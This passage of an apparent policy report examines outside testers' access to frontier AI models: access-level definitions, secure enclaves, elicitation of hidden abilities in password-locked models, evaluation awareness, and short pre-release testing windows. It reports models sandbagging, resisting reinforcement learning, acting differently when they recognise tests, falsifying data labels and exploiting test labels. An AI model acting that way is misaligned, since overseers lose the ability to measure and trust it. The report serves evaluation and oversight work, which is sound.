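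White-box methods can strengthen a reassuring result as well as uncover dangers. Casper and colleagues argue that a model which withstands white-box attacks offers greater assurance than one which has faced only weaker attacks. In Kaur's terms, a white-box campaign would have been more likely to succeed against a dangerous model, so its failure is stronger evidence that the model is safe. How much stronger is an empirical question, and the methods are still developing. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 agreed that mature methods for interpreting a model's internals would be especially valuable for evaluation, but disagreed about whether the field could achieve them.

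This depth of access also exposes the developer's most valuable property. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. A tester who sees enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model even without a copy of the weights.

### What the model itself cannot show

Some explanations for a test result lie outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to information such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment plans and the developer's own test results. If the model in the example had succeeded, the team would want to know whether its training data included a published solution to the network. Bucknall and colleagues give the real example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. This ability is less impressive given that the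 model's training data may have contained many similar drawings.

After a failure, the developer's internal results are more useful. If its own staff got the model further into a similar network, the outside team knows that it under-elicited the model and can ask which tools the staff used. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is reassuring if accurate, but full transcripts would let a tester check it and look for weak methods.

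Documents cannot replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even with the complete training data. Testers also need documents, because no amount of access to one model reveals what else the company runs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The risk may also change after the test if the developer gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter.

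Hurel and colleagues rate training data as high-risk to share because a competitor or a foreign state could use it to rebuild the model's abilities. Internal test reports are less sensitive overall, but an attacker could use them to learn which weaknesses the developer has found.

### What a rule means by "white-box"

The main sources use the same labels for different things:

| What the tester gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
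|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Not listed | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Helpful-only model | Not listed | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Full activations | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Separate heading, "model information" | Outside-the-box |

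Grey-box here means limited access to internals. The meanings of these labels can vary even within one paper. In Brundage and colleagues' paper, the glossary includes training data in white-box access, but the table of access levels puts it outside the box.

If a law gave auditors "white-box access" to the model in the cyber test, Casper and colleagues' definition would require the developer to allow fine-tuning. Under the table in Brundage and colleagues' paper, the developer could reveal every activation but still refuse both fine-tuning and a helpful-only model, which might be the quickest ways to explain the failure. An auditor with its own copy of the weights could fine-tune the model anyway, so the definition matters most when the auditor has to work through the developer's interface. A requirement for "grey-box" access would be even easier to satisfy, since a developer might offer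 only token probabilities. A rule would be clearer if it listed the operations that testers must be able to perform.

European rules currently leave this open. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make that concrete, each including everything in the level before it:

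| Level | Access to the model | Information | Testing time | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, safeguards and internal findings | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning; token probabilities; sampling settings; filter responses | Detailed internal test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
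| AL3 | Full activations and gradients; custom training objectives; direct access to filters | Breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the EU code based on their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the code is open to others. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but move raw chain of thought up to AL2, so even these labels need a list of what each level includes.

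Charnock and colleagues say that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today because companies had already granted many of its parts. OpenAI had offered fine-tuning on custom data and shown users token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had shared details of their safeguards with government testers. These precedents are good evidence that each part is technically feasible. But they involve different models, years and recipients, so they do not show that any tester has had full AL2 access to a new frontier model. Charnock and colleagues also expect AL2 to pose no significant security risk, which fits poorly with Hurel and colleagues' view of write access unless developers isolate the fine-tuning.

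Cost also limits what testers can do. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit that takes several weeks to a few months and relies mainly on black-box access could cost $300,000 to $600,000. They say such an audit cannot detect abilities that require sophisticated elicitation. The next level up, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, might cost $1 million or more.

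In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues also wrote that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights are not public. That November, Trask, Messing and colleagues wrote in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, including work on activations. They added that these tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its own employees, and they named no outside team that had studied a closed frontier model this way. There may now be exceptions to the January claim, but white-box testing by independent outsiders still appears to be rare.

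### Studying internals without taking the weights

Developers have good reason not to send weights to every tester. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But most white-box methods do not require the tester to hold a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

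The tester also has secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues say a privacy problem exists when one party needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this is true in both directions. In the cyber test, the team wants a helpful-only model and its activations, which the developer would rather not expose. The developer may want to watch how the team uses them, while the team wants to hide the network's layout and its attack methods. If those leaked into training data, the next model might score well because it had seen the answers. The developer could also train the model to fail or refuse on that particular test. Some cyber tests also contain information that could help an attacker.

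A research interface is the most direct solution. The team sends its code to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. Bucknall and Trager proposed such an interface in 2023, with access to logits, fine-tuning, stable model versions and sets of related models. The weights stay on the developer's servers, although a tester who can request unlimited activations may still extract a lot of information. The interface gives the tester little privacy, because the prompts and code pass through the developer's computers. The developer can promise not to keep or use them, but the tester has to trust that promise.

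Alternatively, the testers can work at the developer's offices or on computers that it supplies and monitors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies planning a merger do something similar when they let selected people examine confidential files in an isolated "clean room". This arrangement also works for documents and interviews, but it takes up the developer's staff time, and the monitoring that stops testers from taking secrets out may show the developer what they are testing.

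Secure enclaves are meant to protect both the developer's weights and the tester's prompts. An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company running the computer cannot read it. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, and the developer and the tester each check that it matches software they have approved. The developer then uploads the weights and the tester uploads the prompts. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results that both have agreed to, and shuts down.

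Trask and colleagues, most of them from Google and the privacy-software group OpenMined, tried this on a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI supplied prompts that no model had processed before, from a private benchmark covering hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. These tests went considerably further than an earlier trial by UK AISI and Anthropic, which had used only the old, small GPT-2 model and five rows of test data.

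The protection was still incomplete. Google could not run the model using only open-source components, so the testers could not inspect all of the code, and AVERI accepted this. Google also signed and verified the report that confirmed what software was running. An enclave's guarantee normally depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so the testers had to trust the company they wanted to hide their prompts from.

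The pilot was also much simpler than the cyber test. It used one graphics processor, while frontier models need many connected machines. It collected answers to prompts and did not examine activations or gradients. A simulated network attack would require the enclave to exchange thousands of commands and results with the network, and each connection would need protection. Trask and colleagues say that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review take more effort.

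Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls, including credentials that expire automatically, security screening for testers and logs of each session. Some of these controls recreate the conflict Bucknall and colleagues describe, because a developer that reviews every session can learn the test. Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, while most of the procedures and all the contract terms are joint responsibilities. Their framework leaves out government regulators. A regulator could hold a copy of the weights on its own secure computers, which would keep its tests private but make it responsible for preventing theft of the weights.

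## How much more capability does deeper access uncover?

To measure what an elicitation method misses, researchers have to know what the model can really do. Nobody knows that for a new frontier model, so most experiments use models in which the researchers hid an ability themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Someone who does not know the password then tries to raise the score. Because the researchers know the score with the password, they can calculate how much of the hidden ability came back:

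share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 30% without the password and 80% with it, a tester who raises the score to 70% without the password has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80% of them.

A password-locked model can stand in for a model with an ability that nobody has found the right prompt for, or for one that is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

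### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on coding, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution. The experiment showed that fine-tuning can work with very little data, but not how much more performance it recovers than prompting, because the researchers had not specifically tried to make the locks resist clever prompts.

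*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) directly compares five attacks that change only the prompt with six that tamper with a model's weights or activations. The researchers applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. This produced 65 versions of the model. They used all eleven attacks on each version and tested it with multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

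The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, about the same as guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised these scores by 1 to 14 percentage points. The strongest tampering attack raised seven of the eight by 31 to 47 points, which brought some back to roughly the original level. It raised the eighth by only 8 points, but that model had lost much of its general ability to write. Fine-tuning was especially effective and took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

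The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI also supplied an attack that most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions, so skilled prompting occasionally found more. But two of the five published prompt attacks used gradients to search for effective wording, which a tester with only black-box access could not do directly, so the usual gap between black-box testing and fine-tuning may be larger than these results suggest.

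In the untouched model, where nobody had suppressed the knowledge, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, and the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. Fine-tuning access therefore seems to have helped mainly by undoing the suppression, so these results are weak evidence about a model that performs badly because it needs better tools.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found a much less regular pattern in larger models. They instructed four models to answer questions wrongly and gave them an incentive to do so, then tried to recover the correct answers while leaving the instruction in place. The prompt-level methods were showing the model five worked examples and writing the beginning of its reply. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions that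 each model answered correctly. The last column gives results for a form of training that also uses the model's activations.

| Model | Told to underperform | Better prompt-level method | Better ordinary fine-tuning | Training guided by internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 31 | 68 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 73 | 64 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 51 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 28 | 74 | 77 |

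Fine-tuning scored 47 points higher than prompting on the Llama model but 9 points lower on the Qwen model. A tester who had worked only with Qwen might have concluded that fine-tuning access was unnecessary. Prompting also did better on two password-locked Mistral models, where prompts with five worked examples brought accuracy to 58% and 51%, compared with 39% and 21% for the better kind of ordinary fine-tuning.

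The training recipe may explain part of that last result. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU and adjusted every method's settings on MMLU alone. Other researchers have had far more success fine-tuning password-locked models, so a poor result from fine-tuning can itself reflect under-elicitation.

### An audit with and without training

In a real test, auditors do not know whether the model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this uncertainty. Researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives. The second team had to work out which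 models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They thought there was only a 25% chance that another, Cedar, was sandbagging, and wrote that it was the only one of the five that should be deployed. But Cedar was underperforming on all five tests in the game. Prompting misled the auditors because harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task.

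The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer from a test, and its score rose above the level it reached with the password. They raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging to 96%.

But the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly overall. The other sandbagging model, Oak, hid its ability only on a hacking exercise that involved using tools, and the auditors ran out of time to train any model on that exercise. Their estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. When the researchers later trained Oak on one demonstration of the exercise, its score rose by about 35 points. The auditors' access was therefore enough to find this hidden ability, but they needed more time.

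Oak's result also shows how hard it is to separate hidden skills from new ones. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercise by only 13 points, far less than fine-tuning did, so fine-tuning must have done more to improve the model than remove the lock. Some harmless models improved too, by about 10 points on certain tests.

Such improvements are false alarms if the auditor is trying to prove that a model is sandbagging. These false alarms matter less if a dangerous-capability threshold covers what a model can do after further training, because the reason for an earlier low score is then secondary. Taylor and colleagues accordingly recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. They caution that their sample of ten models, including five from an easier trial game, is too small to estimate how often any method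 would succeed.

### When fine-tuning fails

Fine-tuning works best when the tester can show the model good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated their experiment with demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model whose answers were often wrong. The locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, however many demonstrations they received. The researchers noted that this weakened the evidence from a test Anthropic had reported in 2024, in which it fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

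This limitation could become more serious as models improve. A tester can write the solution to a school mathematics problem, but may be unable to demonstrate a novel cyberattack or a long research project that the model could complete. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning models often develop their own ways of working through a problem. Training them on another model's solutions might disrupt that reasoning and lower their scores.

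Training a model on demonstrations from one task only sometimes improves its performance on others. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, improved on most tests after training on just one of them. Oak did not, because it underperformed only on the hacking exercise. Greenblatt and colleagues had found better transfer, even between coding and mathematics, but their training examples came from tasks on which the model was locked. Training on a task the lock did not cover was not very effective. A tester who does not know which abilities a model is hiding would therefore have to obtain demonstrations for each dangerous task.

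Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not reappear, and performance on other tests mostly declined. The method had worked in some earlier experiments, which used training material closer to the test. The result suggests that testing such a helpful-only model may not rule out sandbagging.

If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer, they can instead use reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden coding ability this way. They did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, although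 fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the ability.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations does not always uncover a hidden ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, fine-tuned eleven password-locked models and recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance. On a version with an additional defence against elicitation, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, while the password restored nearly all of it. A tester with permission to fine-tune that version, but without the password, would have underestimated what it could do.

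### What internals add to fine-tuning

Once a tester can fine-tune a model, seeing its activations has usually added little, at least in these experiments. Le and colleagues report that in Hofstätter and colleagues' benchmark, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), fine-tuning could draw out hidden abilities but a common method of editing activations could not. Le and colleagues thought the editing method was at fault, so they tried another. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then set a small part of the activations to their honest-answer values during the test.

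The new method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on the same eleven models. It did slightly better than fine-tuning on some and slightly worse on others, with no difference larger than 8 percentage points. It also failed on the model with the extra defence. Le and colleagues say their method matches fine-tuning but does not beat it. Its advantages are that it leaves the weights unchanged and helps locate where the model suppresses the ability.

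The method also needs examples of the model doing its best, which an outside tester may not have. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers were enough, and the honest answers did not have to concern the dangerous subject. Examples from school science recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about weapons. But the researchers got those examples by unlocking the model with a password. Without using the password at all, they recovered only about 28%.

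*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) raises a practical objection to relying on such methods: editing activations requires access to the weights, and a tester with that access could usually draw out the hidden ability by fine-tuning anyway. The objection is weaker if the developer runs an interface that lets outsiders edit activations without holding the weights.

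Niyigaba and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from access to internals. They identified which parts of a model changed most between honest and deliberately poor answers, and trained only small adjustments to those parts. In the MMLU results above, this method beat the better kind of ordinary fine-tuning by between 1 and 7 points. Its results also varied less between repeated runs, with a spread of about 1 point on Qwen3-32B, compared with 19 for full fine-tuning. An outside team with time for only one or two training runs may value that reliability more than the higher average.

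The benefit was larger on the two password-locked Mistral models, where the internals-guided method scored 13 and 30 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. But simple prompting beat the internals-guided method on one of them and nearly matched it on the other. On these models, white-box access looked most useful when compared with fine-tuning that had gone badly.

In Taylor and colleagues' game, internals helped in a different way. Before the auditors could train the models, their best evidence against Cedar came from a probe trained to recognise signs of deception in activations, which gave high readings for Cedar across many tests. The auditors did not trust the probe enough to act on it, partly because it also reacted to harmless double negatives. The probe for Oak did not work. When the researchers later added random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt sandbagging, scores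 rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it was not. That difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

White-box results can also help predict how well untried attacks will work. Che and colleagues used the success of some attacks to predict how vulnerable each model would be to the worst prompt attack. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.83 when tampering attacks were included and 0.77 when they were not. This improvement is modest, but it matters for closed models, whose customers can only send prompts. A tester might use internals to estimate how well the attacks those customers eventually discover will work.

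### Why a model built to hide an ability is an imperfect stand-in

Researchers know what ability a locked model has and what condition reveals it, which makes the experiments possible but may also make them too easy. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a locked model may follow a simple rule about the password, while a real model's ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways. They also trained their models to perform well on each task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill a model acquired incidentally.

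Their own results give some idea of how much the method of hiding a capability matters. In a toy experiment with very small models, removing a lock that was present from the start of training took two to four times as much data as removing one added afterward. That was still a small amount of data, but frontier models go through far longer and more varied training than these toy models did.

Le and colleagues found stronger evidence that results may not carry over. They made models underperform by instruction, by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and each method produced a different pattern in the activations. An activation edit based on instructed underperformance recovered almost none of the lost performance in models that had learned to underperform through fine-tuning. If a frontier model came to underperform in some other way, a method that worked on every model deliberately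 made to underperform might still fail.

Real sandbagging could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about whether to do it. A model that had to decide which tests to fail might reveal its plan in its chain of thought. But it could also adapt to attempts to elicit its capabilities, which a password-locked model does not do. Taylor and colleagues are therefore cautious about their success with fine-tuning, and they do not claim to know whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to find than the artificial kind.

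The models and tasks are also limited. The largest model in the MMLU comparison has 70 billion parameters, Che and colleagues used variants of a single 8-billion-parameter model, and most of the tests have short answers that a computer can mark. Relying on short answers can distort the measurement. On one model with the extra defence, Le and colleagues appeared to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which multiple-choice answer the model favoured. When they let it write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%. A dangerous-capability test such as the network attack requires many consecutive coherent steps, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

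Experiments on locked models also leave out a large part of ordinary elicitation. They show how well testers can remove suppression, which is only one reason a capability test might give too low a result. The password reveals only what the model could already do with the right prompt, not how much more it could do with a better tool, a larger computing budget or several copies working together.

### Models that recognise a test

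Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness could behave well during an evaluation and then act differently in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside testers need more than black-box access to deal with this problem.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions, which are a sign of scheming. Apollo Research's policy article reports that removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning into other cases lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

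Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation would be. It required permission to edit the chain of thought and have the model continue from the edited text, which a tester who can only send prompts and read the reasoning cannot do. It did not require access to activations, gradients or weights, so it supports giving testers deeper access than most get, though not necessarily full white-box access.

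The argument for access to activations is that a model may be aware it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looked for such awareness in Claude Mythos Preview with an "activation verbalizer", a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

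Anthropic's system card for the model reports signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behavioural tests. According to Apollo Research, 6.5% of turns showed unspoken awareness, 0.8% showed awareness that the model expressed, and the remaining 0.3% showed both. A tester who could read only the model's text would therefore have missed about six in seven of the turns Anthropic flagged.

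Counting by turn also makes the problem look smaller than counting by conversation. Anthropic found at least some unspoken awareness in 28.7% of separate conversations. By contrast, it found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns when its own staff were using the model for coding. The tool was evidently not flagging turns at random, although Anthropic warns in the card that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

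The measurement still has weaknesses. Another 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify. Anthropic also trained a probe to recognise evaluation awareness, but its readings agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions. The company gives most weight to cases that both methods flagged. An outsider with access to activations would have to resolve the same disagreements to work out what the model believes.

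Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. It suppressed the activation patterns associated with being tested and compared the effect with that of suppressing unrelated patterns. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models under normal conditions. Anthropic ran this experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the final version might have responded differently.

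Apollo Research goes further than these results support when it asks evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83% of turns, and saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness and the rest. The assumption may still be a sensible precaution, especially since awareness could be harder to detect in the next model. Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness is also significant in the later Mythos 5, which does not always express it. But the size of the effect has to be measured for each model.

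Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome, since it runs evaluations of this kind for developers and would receive the access it recommends. That includes access to activations, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, and models with fewer safeguards. It also recommends that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own team used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

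Under one of the proposals, a developer that can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests could offer outside testers a version of the model with the suppression switched on, without exposing the model's internals. Testers would send ordinary prompts to both this version and the normal model and compare the answers. They would have to trust that the developer had identified the right activation patterns, or ask for enough access to check.

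All of these measurements concern how a model chooses to behave, while a dangerous-capability threshold concerns what it can do. A model could hide an ability if it recognised a capability test and deliberately failed it, but neither the o3 experiment nor Anthropic's suppression experiment showed a model becoming more capable once it stopped suspecting a test. These results are strong reasons to give deeper access to people who test for scheming, but weaker evidence about how much ability a cyber or biology test would miss without that access.

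### What a clean result is worth with deeper access

The experiments suggest that deeper access generally reduces missed capabilities, but they do not give a single figure that a regulator could apply to every model. The gain was largest when someone had suppressed an ability and the tester had good demonstrations of the task. It was small or absent when prompting already worked, when the demonstrations were poor or when the model resisted training. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Access to model internals more often added reliability or an explanation than a much higher score.

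How much this matters for a release decision depends on what share of dangerous models the tests would catch. Nobody has established the real detection rates for frontier models, but suppose that prompting would expose half of the dangerous models, fine-tuning would expose nine in ten, and neither would ever flag a safe one. A clean result from prompting would then halve the odds that a model is dangerous, while a clean result from fine-tuning would cut them to a tenth of what they were. If fine-tuning also exposed only half of the dangerous models, because nobody could demonstrate the task, a clean result from it would lower the odds no more than one from prompting.

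Testers could partly fill this gap by checking their methods on the model itself. Greenblatt and colleagues propose using password-locked models to stress-test elicitation techniques. A developer could hide a known ability behind a password in a copy of its new model, and an outside team without the password could try to recover it. If the team recovered 95% of it, its failure to find a dangerous ability in the original would deserve more weight than if it had recovered 30%. The exercise would not reproduce every way a real ability might stay hidden, but it would measure what this team could do with this model instead of relying on a general assumption about the value of access.

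## How long do outside testers get, and which version do they test?

Outside testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model or study its internals benefit only if they have time to do so. Their results are also of little use for judging a release unless the model they tested resembles the one customers will get. Developers usually control both the schedule and the choice of version, so a rule could give outsiders deep access and still leave developers with much of their advantage.

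### Testing windows since 2024

Developers report some testing periods in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, and testers report others themselves. miclchen collected these periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with help from Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The table's last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the other rows come from miclchen's list. Charnock and colleagues give the same figure as miclchen for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

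| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version or dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Testing ended three days before release |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 days by OpenAI's count |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before release |
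| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Under a week | UK AISI had an early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing began 11 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | CAISI had a one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | A near-final version |

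GPT-5 had the longest documented testing window among the recent models. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. The four weeks from first checkpoint to release included about 20 business days, which is an appropriate period for most evaluations under the EU's code. But METR's work took only three of those weeks, and miclchen could not tell whether METR's access lasted until release.

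These figures tend to overstate the time spent testing. A team that receives a model a week before launch has to use part of that week to set up its tests, write up the results and discuss them with the developer. The table also may not represent the industry, because many outside tests have no published length.

UK AISI's testing time fell from 8 days to 3 working days between two consecutive Claude Opus models. This is a fairer comparison than the fall from three weeks for GPT-5 to three days for Astra, which doesn't establish a trend because METR and Apollo were doing different jobs. eWeek reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although Anthropic reports that METR did some outside testing of that generation of models.

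### The assessment that Apollo did not give

Claude Opus 4.6 shows what can happen when testers need more time than the schedule allows. Anthropic released the model on February 5, 2026. Apollo Research had received one checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and a second on Monday, January 26. Even if Apollo had kept its access until launch, it would have had only eight full working days with the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

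Apollo found no "egregious misalignment" in preliminary testing, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), which treats the case as an example of evaluation awareness. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use, even when it did not say so. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, repeating that test will not reveal how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give any formal assessment.

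Anthropic's own staff did run such experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes tests in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. They could study snapshots from throughout training and use the company's interpretability tools. Even so, the card has a section on keeping evaluations sound under time pressure, so the schedule seems to have affected insiders too.

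Apollo's decision is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was unsafe, but it should not count as reassurance either. METR (2026), a review published the month after release, reports Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. Anthropic listed "external testing" as part of that assessment. UK AISI's three days of work may give the claim some support, but Apollo's work gives it almost none because Apollo did not think it had done enough to reach a conclusion.

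Seven months later, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and did publish results. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given how often it showed this awareness and how little time there was for testing. A regulator can therefore be almost as uncertain after a completed outside test as it would be without one.

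### What testers do with more time

Testers can do some of their work faster if they have enough computing power. Apollo ran one simulated research task on Astra 10,000 times and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a team that ran the task 100 times would have about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, since (1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84. Apollo could collect so many samples because OpenAI gave it high-speed access for two of its three days.

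But testing can require a lot of computing. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. An outside team would need about 2,800 of these chips running continuously to do the same amount of computing in three days.

Other work has to happen in sequence. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, without suggesting any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. A team with two days of access could have completed this 41-hour sequence once, and only if it had noticed the mistake almost immediately. Running several attempts at once would have shown how often Astra succeeds, but would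 not have shortened any of them.

Reading transcripts is slow too, but it can show that a score is misleading. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to identify which of five designs would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Transcripts showed that some checkpoints had inferred the number from a label in the test's software. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason.

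Even developers may find errors only weeks after release. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on a web-research test a month after release, when a better detector flagged answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. In the multi-agent version, Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 questions, and the model still got 8 right. The overall score fell only from 86.8% to 86.6%, but Anthropic had to rerun the questions to learn that the error was so small.

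Developing new tests probably takes the longest. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design methods, build custom tools or rerun failed tests. They rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks, which tend to reveal only obvious problems. Testers can prepare some tasks before the model arrives, but they cannot yet know which tasks will be too easy for it or which ones it will recognise as tests.

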